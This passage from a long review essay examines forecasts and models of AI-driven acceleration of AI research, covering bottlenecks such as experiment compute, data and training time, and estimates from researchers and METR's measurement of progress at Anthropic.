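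Citing this result, Chan and colleagues write that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. They add that better algorithms alone don't solve the problem, because experiments and training become more efficient by the same factor. For example, if a company with enough chips for ten near-frontier experiments a year doubles the efficiency of its algorithms, it could run twenty of the old experiments. But its best model has improved too, so it can still run only ten experiments near the new frontier.

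The two estimates imply opposite conclusions, and the data don't settle which is right. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the higher estimate, but they point out that if the model behind it described research correctly, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result. For the lower estimate, they had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, although it is one of the inputs they are trying to study. They warn that the estimate could therefore be badly wrong.

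Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report a very different split for OpenAI in 2024: 90% of its R&D computing power went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That is nine times as much for research as for training, rather than a third as much. The two figures may count different things. An error in the ratio would matter little if the ratio had stayed constant, but the public data don't show that it did.

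The higher estimate is also uncertain, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power another way. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold, although close enough that the true value could be above it. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

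Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil think the need to run experiments limits AI progress. They worked on AI forecasting at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), they pointed out that AI algorithms began to improve faster just when computing power began to grow faster. New algorithms also tend to come from companies with many chips, and many of the important ones, including the transformer, were ways of using chips better.

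Their host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that two trends can rise together without one causing the other, and that OpenAI had overtaken DeepMind with much less computing power. His guests answered that either input can hold a company back, so a badly run laboratory can waste its chips. Patel also argued that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments, since a GPT-4-scale training run keeps getting cheaper. This would answer Chan and colleagues' point if researchers could still learn what they need to know about much larger models from experiments on that scale.

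Patel then cited a survey by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in which AI researchers expected to make about a third as much progress with a thirtieth of their computing power. Kokotajlo chose a thirtieth because an AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person, using the same chips, has a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thought. If it made a third as much progress per hour of thought, it would still progress ten times as fast as the person. But Erdil and Besiroglu objected that a researcher who loses chips can still use the discoveries of everyone who kept theirs. Nobody has seen what happens when the whole industry has a thirtieth of its computing power, so the researchers' answers probably understate how much progress would slow.

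The best hope of escaping this limit is to learn more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of frontier scale were as informative as a full-sized one, a company could run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage like this doesn't change whether an explosion occurs, so AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly bring such improvements, and researchers can already extrapolate from very small models. However, small experiments may miss ideas that help mainly at large scale, as the transformer did.

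### Tasks that AI can't do

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up all but ten days of the work. If AI does the other 90 days' work in nine days, the project takes 19 days, so it is about five times as fast. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take ten days, so it can never be more than ten times as fast.

The calculation assumes that nothing can shorten those ten days. In Davidson's 2023 model, by contrast, a tenfold gain is the minimum from automating 90% of research, because people can move to the remaining tasks. His assumption suits work that many people can share, but not decisions about research direction that one person has to make, or time spent waiting for a result.

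The limit also rises as AI learns to do more. If the share of work that AI can't speed up halves every year, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the greatest possible speed-up goes from 10 times to 20 times to 40 times. Progress can therefore keep accelerating if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, worked out when growth would become explosive in a model with several kinds of research, where progress in one makes the others more productive. For growth to speed up, a 1% improvement in a technology has to raise the amount of new progress each year by more than 1%. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% improvement in software raises yearly progress in software by 0.6% and in chips by 0.5%, and that a 1% improvement in chips raises yearly progress in chips by 0.6% and in software by 0.5%.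 Growth in either technology would slow down on its own. But when both improve by 1%, yearly progress in each rises by 1.1%, so growth accelerates.

Davidson and his co-authors also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years when they fully automate software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Ord's reasons for doubting infinite growth also apply here, but growth would be extraordinary long before that point.

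The result shows that hard tasks needn't stop the acceleration, but not whether AI will master them quickly enough. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they will hold back the rest. In a newer model, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI becomes more efficient while it takes over a growing share of research tasks. The model covers only whether AI labour can replace human labour, and leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training.

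Uneven automation could also produce brief accelerations that people mistake for lasting ones. Cunningham and colleagues call these "growth spurts". Suppose that developing a model involves two processes, each using 50 units of computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency roughly doubles. Further work on the improved process then saves almost nothing, and progress stalls until AI can improve the other one too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

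They also estimated how close AI is to an acceleration that would continue without more chips or people. They measured AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. For that acceleration to happen, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since coding agents appeared, though they see ample evidence that the figure has been rising.

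### Data outside maths and coding

Language models first learned mostly from internet text and examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the existing pace of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are.

In mathematics and programming, developers have partly got around this by having the model generate its own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. A computer can check a proof or run a program within seconds, so this training can continue as long as chips are available. Much of AI research works this way too, because an AI can change a training program, run it and measure the result. In biology, an experiment may take weeks and still give an ambiguous answer.

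The data limit is therefore more likely to confine an acceleration to some abilities than to prevent it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broader ones that raise economic output. The feedback loop requires only the abilities that improve algorithms, so AI might design its successors ever faster while getting better at medicine or management no faster than before. They add that this progress could eventually spread to fields where results are harder to check. They also mention research finding that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, in which case data may not be a serious limit.

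### Training runs of three months or more

Even with plenty of chips and ideas, a company has to wait while its next model trains. Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most significant of the processes that take a fixed amount of time, and report that they can last three months or more. If each generation has to finish training before work on the next can start, three-month runs allow at most four generations a year. To fit ten years of ordinary progress into one year, each generation would have to bring two and a half years' worth.

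Companies could avoid part of the delay by improving a model after its main training run, as they already do, and by using more efficient algorithms to shorten the run. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, a company could train an equally capable model in nine days instead of 90. It could instead spend the full 90 days training a much better model, but it can't get both benefits in full, so shorter generations mean smaller improvements from one model to the next. There is no direct evidence of how much training time would slow a company that had automated its research, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these methods can reduce the delay.

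The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reports in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that few people now think an intelligence explosion could happen overnight, because experiments and training runs take time. It thinks one could happen over months, in a world that otherwise looks much like today's. These delays are a good argument against "foom" for AI that improves by training successors, but a weaker one for the AI Yudkowsky described in 2008, which rewrites its own design and might not need a long training run.

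### Erdil and Besiroglu's alternative

Erdil and Besiroglu reject the idea that automated research would set off the acceleration. Besiroglu told Patel that speaking of an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Growth came from the combination of far more engine power and changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. He expects the same of AI. He thinks a shortage of good reasoning isn't the main thing holding the world back, so new technology will also have to wait for supply chains, demand and inventions in other industries.

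They still expect the economy to double every year or two once AI has automated work broadly enough to produce more chips, power stations and data as well as more ideas. Cotra describes a similar "slow" view, in which AI has to take over physical production too.

On the podcast, they expected AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does by around 2045. They estimated that AI had gained roughly one major ability every three years, or with every thousandfold increase in computing power, starting with games and continuing with language and reasoning. They thought AI companies could increase computing power by a further factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 before the cost became a sizeable share of world output. At the old rate, that would add about one more major ability, but they thought AI might still need several, such as working coherently for long periods and acting on its own.

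In 2025, Erdil separately argued for a median of about twenty years until AI can do all remote work. He estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from such work. The chip maker Nvidia's revenue would reach that figure in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its average rate. He expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but grew far more slowly afterward. He still put the chance of full automation within ten years at around 30%.

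Nvidia's revenue is an odd measure of automation because it reflects what companies spend on AI rather than what AI does for them. The extrapolation also assumes there will be no accelerating feedback loop, so it isn't evidence against one. Erdil's case against the loop rests mainly on limits on experiments and data, and on his view that AI research is about as hard to automate as other remote work.

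He also expected AI's advantage in speed and cost to shrink as the work got harder. Computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, he wrote, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks such as researching a question online. If the trend continued, an AI able to do a researcher's whole job might cost far more to run than existing systems. That would undermine Chan and colleagues' estimate of millions of AI researchers.

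People who expect acceleration have a good reply to the argument that AI research is hard to automate. Chan and colleagues point out that the research is mostly digital, often has clear measures of success, and happens inside companies that know their own work better than anyone else's. They report that the best systems can now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from tasks that took seconds in 2023. But such tasks are only part of the job, and Erdil argued that jobs contain much more than the tasks people list.

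Another reply is that AI companies don't have to wait for the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the economic loop can run inside a single firm, where better AI brings in more revenue and the revenue buys more chips, and they consider this effect already obvious. The simulation by Davidson and colleagues includes the economic loop that Erdil and Besiroglu emphasise, but it requires AI to do only 5% of the work outside software research. If that is roughly right, the broad acceleration could begin while most people's jobs looked much the same.

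Erdil gave about a 10% chance that within ten years, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the world's stock of AI chips no more than doubled. That figure is low partly because AI may still be unable to do the research by then. If AI research is no easier to automate than remote work in general, most of that 10% must fall within his 30% chance of full automation, which implies about a one-in-three chance of a software-driven burst once the AI exists. Davidson and Houlden gave only about a 20% chance of ten years' progress in one year, but their test is more demanding because it counts all AI progress and requires the faster pace to last longer.

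Patel asked how likely a software-only explosion would be if AGI arrived in 2027, and one of his guests answered, "Quite high." AGI that early would have to come mostly from better algorithms, since there would be too little time to build many more chips. So the guests' disagreement with people who expect an explosion soon is partly about when AGI will arrive.

### Delay or prevention

Long training runs and slow feedback from the physical world would probably make the acceleration take years instead of months, because they slow each step without limiting the number of steps. Tasks that AI can't yet do would have the same effect as long as their share of the research kept shrinking. If a tenth of research could never be sped up, acceleration would eventually stop, but possibly not before AI was making ten years of progress every year.

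The need for experiments could prevent a software-driven explosion if progress requires tests near the scale of frontier models and AI doesn't keep getting better at learning from smaller ones. Returns to research effort below 1 would also prevent it, even with enough chips. In either case, AI could still speed up chip production and the growth of the economy that pays for it. That acceleration would take years, because people or machines would have to build the factories. On Erdil and Besiroglu's view, it would start only after AI had automated much of the economy.

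## Forecasts and measurements of research speed-up before and after full automation

Most people who model AI R&D expect the acceleration to begin inside the AI companies, and they divide it into two periods. Until full automation, AI helps human researchers work faster, which brings full automation closer. After that, AI does the research without them, and any speed-up affects only later progress.

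Suppose full automation is ten years away at the pace people could manage without AI. It would instead arrive in eight years if AI makes research 1.25 times as fast on average, or in five if AI makes it twice as fast. Changing only the estimated speed-up from 1.25 to 2 therefore moves the forecast by three years.

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes an early intelligence explosion. By the end of that year, its forecasters had also lowered their estimate of how much AI would help before full automation, and had moved their date for automated coding back by several years.

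### From coding to research taste to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's new model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), starts from a measurement by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR records how long software tasks take skilled people, then estimates an AI's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This horizon has grown roughly exponentially. The forecasters use a stricter version that requires an 80% success rate. The simplest forecast extends the trend until the horizon seems long enough for an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff.

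The AI Futures Project adjusts this trend down because growth in chips, spending and staff will probably slow, and up because AI will help with research. The forecasters also think the horizon must eventually become infinite, because some future AI will outperform people at coding tasks of every length. An exponential curve never becomes infinite, so they assume that successive doublings of the horizon get easier. With Daniel Kokotajlo's inputs, the automated coder arrives in about 2029, but with a plain exponential it arrives in 2034. If the horizon doubles every four months, as it had more recently, even the plain exponential gives 2030.

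After coding is automated, people still choose research directions, pick experiments and interpret the results. The forecasters call skill at this "research taste". The second stage ends when an AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher, so that it can do all of AI R&D. This happens sooner if AI already has good taste when it takes over the coding and if its taste improves quickly, but later if faster coding mostly leaves the company waiting for chips to run experiments.

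The third stage ends with superintelligence, which the project defines as an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, beats the best human by twice as much as the best human beats the median professional. The fastest route is a "taste-only singularity", in which research keeps accelerating only because AIs get better at choosing experiments. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, but the remaining ideas get harder to find.

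To compare the two effects, the forecasters ask how long each doubling of research speed takes compared with the one before. They call this ratio *b*. In the AI 2027 model it depended on r, the returns to research effort:

b = 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before, but the AIs do that work twice as fast. If *r* is above 1, *b* is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last. The AI 2027 model used values of *r* between about 1.6 and 2.8, and a typical *b* of about 0.7.

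In the new model, the median *b* is 1.2, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8. If the first doubling took six months, the first four would take about 32 months in total, compared with about 15 months if *b* were 0.7. Taste alone therefore doesn't produce an explosion in the typical simulation, though it does in 38% of simulations, and 17% are at least as aggressive as AI 2027. Takeoff can still be fairly quick without such an explosion, because the company keeps adding chips and better coding also helps a little.

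These numbers depend on how quickly AI's research taste will improve, which nobody has measured directly. The project estimated this rate from how quickly AIs had passed through the human range on other measures. Unlike Davidson and Houlden's approach, which converts all progress into extra researchers, this approach can represent an AI that makes better decisions.

With inputs from Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model produces superintelligence within a year of the automated coder in 26% of simulations and within three years in 43%. His overall estimates are 30% and 60%. He raised the second figure more because the model leaves out AI that designs chips, builds factories and automates the rest of the economy. His median is therefore less than three years, similar to Davidson's three-year median in 2023, though Davidson measured from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive work.

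In the model, earlier takeoffs tend to be faster. Among simulations in which AI reaches very advanced coding ability in 2027, 35% are more aggressive than the AI 2027 scenario, about twice the share in all simulations. Kokotajlo doubts this connection. He suspects a later takeoff could be extremely fast, because the world would have far more chips by the time AI could do the research.

### Back by up to five years, then forward by one and a half

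AI 2027 used a more demanding milestone, the "superhuman coder", which is an AI as productive as a company would be if all its programmers were as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each. With middle values for every input, the old model reached this milestone in January 2027 if the time horizon grew faster than exponentially, or in September 2028 if it grew exponentially. The new model reaches it in December 2031, about 3 to 5 years later.

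The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference approximately:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Chips and staff at the leading company grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need chips as well as researchers | 1 year |
| Other new estimates, mostly about the time horizon | 1 year |

Part of the two-year delay comes from correcting a mistake about diminishing returns. The old model implied that if AI permanently doubled research effort, software would improve twice as fast forever. But in the growth equation with β at 0.5, the pace would return to its original level once software had become four times as efficient, unless research effort kept growing.

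The rest comes from different estimates of how much intermediate AIs speed up research. The old model assumed that an AI halfway to the superhuman coder, measured in factors of ten of effective compute, would provide half the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. If the superhuman coder made research nine times as fast, an AI at the halfway point would make it three times as fast. The new model gives smaller speed-ups for these intermediate AIs. About half of this reduction is due to a bug in the old model, and the other half to the choice of method.

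The date moved mainly because the forecasters corrected their model, not because AI progress was slower than they had expected. An error in estimating how much AI helps with research before full automation had shifted the date by about two years, which is a good reason to distrust the exact dates.

But new evidence soon led Kokotajlo and Lifland to expect the automated coder earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They now described the milestone as the point when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work, which is Cotra's "parity" applied to programming.

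Kokotajlo and Lifland had previously estimated that METR's time horizon doubled every five and a half months. After METR updated its test and measured newer models, Kokotajlo lowered this to four months and Lifland to four and a half. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and he reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. At a doubling every four months, that change alone brings his forecast forward by a little over six months.

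Kokotajlo reports that both men also moved their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, again by about a year and a half. The evidence shifted their expected dates for each milestone but left the gap between the medians about the same.

### A model that never reaches 100%

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, wanted to know whether such forecasts depended on the AI Futures Model's complexity. It has 33 parameters, and the one for how much easier the horizon's doublings get can by itself move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He describes a model with eight parameters in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has two equations:

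dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E/(C · S))^v)

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of AI R&D tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and computing power contribute, and β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how quickly further effective compute automates the rest.

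The first equation assumes that AI does its share of the tasks, f, so quickly that only the human share takes time. Human labour therefore becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive, which is the minimum in Davidson's formula. If AI does 99% of the tasks, human labour becomes 100 times as productive. Kwa guessed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026.

In the second equation, the share of work that AI does approaches 100% but never reaches it. If 1/v is 2.5, near the middle of Kwa's range, going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 100,000 times as much effective compute. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes another 320 times as much, and each further tenfold cut in the human share multiplies the compute needed by about the same factor.

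Kwa assumed that at the start of 2026, software was improving fivefold and computing power was growing 2.6-fold each year, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. At that rate, a 100,000-fold increase takes about four and a half years. His simulations allow for slower growth in computing power after 2029 and for ideas getting harder to find, and their median date for 99% automation is in mid or late 2032.

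Automation speeds up research surprisingly little in this model. With α at about 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, making human labour 100 times as productive raises research output only about two and a half times. Most of the remaining increase comes from growth in computing power. The percentage growth rate of software efficiency doesn't rise, but in most simulations efficiency is at least 1,000 times as high by 2035, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high. AI could therefore become extremely powerful within ten years without a software-driven intelligence explosion.

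Kwa's model doesn't estimate how quickly superintelligence would follow, because it doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill. He acknowledges that takeoff could be faster than his model implies if superhuman taste made AI development far more efficient. He made conservative assumptions about automation but more generous ones about how well labour and computing power can replace each other.

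He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it. That claim seems too strong to base on a model he built in about 15 hours, mostly from educated guesses. He also could not usefully test the model on earlier years, because AI had automated very little research before 2025. Still, the model shows that a date in the early 2030s doesn't depend on the time horizon growing faster than exponentially, or on AI ever doing all the work.

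### Greenblatt's four or five years in one

In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told 80,000 Hours that there was a 25% chance of AI being able to largely automate AI R&D within four years, and about a 50% chance within eight. His forecasts for progress after such automation ranged from barely any acceleration to an explosion, with a middle estimate of about 20 times the existing pace.

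On an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast recorded in August 2026, Ryan Greenblatt said he expected full automation of AI R&D around 2030 or 2031. His median forecast was that AI would then make four or five years' worth of progress in a single year. A constant 20-fold speed-up would produce 20 years' worth, so he had either lowered his estimate or expected the pace to fall as research got harder.

Greenblatt expected AI that beats people at every job, including jobs it has to learn as it goes, in about 2033. Yet he thought it would probably arrive within a year of full automation. He explained that the gap between two median dates can be longer than the median time between the two events. Suppose three futures are equally likely. Full automation comes in 2029, 2031 or 2035, and the stronger AI follows after 15 years in the first future and after one year in the others. The median dates are 2031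 and 2036, five years apart, although the median gap is one year. Subtracting one forecast date from another can make takeoff look much slower than the forecaster expects.

Most of the interview was about whether AI could learn to do the research. Greenblatt argued that companies can train AIs on small versions of this research, such as improving a tiny language model on eight chips, and check the results automatically. Partial success is also easier to recognise than in mathematics, because a researcher trying to make training twice as fast can see when the method is halfway there. Separate improvements also usually add up.

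Patel doubted that this would teach AI to find new ways of thinking about a problem. His example was scaling laws, which describe how a model improves with more data and computing power. Greenblatt replied that important ideas in machine learning tend to be shallower than those in mathematics, and that anyone can explain scaling laws quickly. He thought AIs were more likely to lack intuition about the messy details of experiments. The hardest part to train would be deciding what to do in very large experiments, because a company gets only a few attempts. This is close to what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, so both forecasts depend heavily on how soon AI acquires it.

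Greenblatt also estimated that fitting five years of overall progress into one year, without five years of new chips, would take about eight years' worth of algorithmic progress. He thought a company using only GPT-3's training compute could now build a model somewhat better than GPT-4, about as good as the best models of three years earlier. GPT-3 was more than six years old, so by this comparison six years of algorithmic progress had produced about as much improvement as three years of overall progress. That ratio implies nearly ten years' worth of algorithmic progress rather than eight, which makes his median a little harder to reach.

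Patel mainly objected that companies had spent billions of dollars on examples and training tasks from human experts, and that an AI improving itself inside a data centre would not have equivalent data about running a chip factory or persuading Congress. Greenblatt thought companies' better methods for building training tasks, often with AI's help, mattered more than the growing number of experts. He guessed companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on computing power as on data. Patel answered that oil is only 1.5% of GDP, but the economy would stop without it.

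Spending shares can't settle that argument. Greenblatt's better answer was that AI could learn to pick up unfamiliar jobs quickly by training in many environments where it has to adapt. It is uncertain how well this would carry over to factories and politics. That matters much less for the speed of AI research than for the step from automated research to AI that beats people at everything.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

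Patel had long been sceptical that AI would improve itself this quickly, but thought Greenblatt made a good case. By late November he expected superintelligence by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

Christiano's timeline had also shortened. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), published on 16 November, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. In 2023 he had given AI a 15% chance of reaching a comparable level by 2030.

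Eleven days later, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked Kokotajlo and Erdil about an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and Erdil at about 20%, and they agreed that their probabilities weren't far apart. Erdil's median for full automation was still 2040.

The table combines these forecasts with those from earlier sections. Where a forecaster gave a date, the interval starts when they made the forecast.

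| Forecaster | Start | End | Interval | Condition | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI able to do 100% | 3 years (median) | Full automation by 2100 | 2023 |
| Greenblatt | Date of forecast | AI able to largely automate AI R&D | 8 years (50% chance) | None | Early 2025 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Full automation of AI R&D | More than 3 years' worth of progress | Under 1 year (60% chance) | No increase in chips | 2025 |
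| AI Futures Model, Lifland's inputs | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Under 1 year (26%), under 3 years (43%) | No AI help with chip production | December 2025 |
| Lifland's own view | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Under 1 year (30%), under 3 years (60%) | None | December 2025 |
| Kwa, METR | January 2026 | 99% of AI R&D automated | About 6.5 years (median) | No wall or deliberate slowdown | February 2026 |
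| Kokotajlo | Date of forecast | Automated coder | About 2 years (median) | None | April 2026 |
| Lifland | Date of forecast | Automated coder | About 4 years (median) | None | April 2026 |
| Chan and colleagues | Full automation of AI R&D | Ten times the existing pace | About 1.5 years | Constant r, no bottlenecks | 2026 |
| Greenblatt | Date of forecast | Full automation of AI R&D | 4 to 5 years | None | August 2026 |
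| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI R&D | 4 to 5 years' worth of progress | 1 year (median) | None | August 2026 |
| Christiano | Date of forecast | Superintelligence | 1 year (one-in-three chance) | Developers don't slow down | November 2026 |
| Patel | Date of forecast | Superintelligence | By 2030 | None | November 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | Date of forecast | Explosion producing AI better than any expert | Before 2029 (over 50%) | None | November 2026 |
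| Erdil | Date of forecast | Explosion producing AI better than any expert | Before 2029 (about 20%) | None | November 2026 |
| Erdil | Date of forecast | Full automation | About 14 years (median) | None | November 2026 |

In most forecasts that start from full automation or from the automated coder, very large changes follow within one to three years. Forecasts of when automation itself will arrive range from about two years to 14 years.

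### What the companies and their staff report

All these forecasts depend on an estimate of how much AI already helps. Kokotajlo wrote in 2025 that he would rather extrapolate programmers' measured productivity gains than METR's time horizon, but nobody had run enough good studies of those gains. Most of the available figures came from the people doing the work or from their employers.

In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey of people who use AI at work. On average, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects this was because they knew about its earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

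Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew on a staff survey in considering whether AI was close to automating the company's R&D. In a review, METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation, a period that AI 2027's forecasters had struggled with.

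In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI R&D that its model Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic reported this figure itself and used its own models to rate the work. The share also doesn't measure how much faster the company progresses. If Claude led the easiest quarter of the work and people did the rest at their old pace, their labour would be about 1.35 times as productive under Kwa's formula. With α at 0.2, research output would rise by only about 6%.

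Anthropic has also set a threshold for AI that speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), the company said in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold. At that time, Anthropic was reporting a rapid increase in what Claude did, but not a sustained doubling of the company's research pace because of AI.

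OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. OpenAI measured this itself. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful four- to eight-hour tasks had still needed human intervention.

Ramez Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat, although AI was improving on many other tests. That month, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself.

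### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best measurement so far is METR's, published on 5 November 2026. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

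METR relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores included three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. Without them the acceleration is harder to see. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the trend jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise did not change. Naam wrote before METR published this evidence, and the evidence weakens the sceptical case considerably.

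Progress could have sped up for reasons other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. According to Rodriguez, METR thought new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though it considered that number very uncertain.

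The research speed-up from AI is therefore somewhat less than twofold. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase and other causes 0.2. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is close to Anthropic's threshold but doesn't clearly exceed it, given how wide METR's range is. According to thezvi, Cotra, who now works at METR, read the findings and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Whether it has depends partly on whether the threshold covers the whole acceleration or only the part due to AI.

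Employees reported much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. People had given them little thought, and a faster researcher doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

In Kwa's model, a 12-fold gain for individuals and a 1.7-fold gain for the company could both be roughly right. With α at 0.2, making labour 12 times as productive multiplies research output by about 1.6, because computing power doesn't grow with it. Across his full range for α, the multiplier runs from 1.3 to 2.4, so the close match to 1.7 is partly luck. For both figures to be right, extra labour would still have to add much less to output than its quantity suggests, as people who worry about computing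 power for experiments have argued.

METR also gave reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But progress may accelerate further as AI takes over more of the work. People at Anthropic told METR that AI mostly assisted them and that its fully autonomous contributions were small but showed some signs of soon mattering more.

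Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's judgement is independent, but it relies on data from Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies accelerate too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

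Even so, the finding surprised people who had studied the question closely. thezvi reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic had published estimates of at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. A year earlier, the AI Futures Project had pushed back its forecast dates, largely because it expected less help from AI before full automation, and METR's result is evidence that it had overcorrected.

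thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation puts AI that improves itself without people less than a year away. METR's finding doesn't establish that. A company can work twice as fast with AI's help while each further improvement in AI adds too little to keep the acceleration going, and Cunningham and colleagues were trying to measure that second quantity. METR saw no evidence of a serious shortage of algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. But its understanding of these limits had changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in the conclusion.

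## What discontinuity theorists still dispute

By the end of 2026, many people in both camps expected AI to speed up its own development, and METR had measured some of that speed-up inside a company. Cotra thinks the disagreement is mostly about timelines, by which she means the time until AI transforms the physical world. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI soon but think it will change the real world very slowly.

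She supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of science, and describes what different people expect next. On the "fast" view, AI that has taken over AI R&D becomes vastly superhuman within months through better software alone, while physical technology hardly changes. Then, in months, weeks or even days, the AI invents things that would have taken people centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology and spacecraft that travel near the speed of light.

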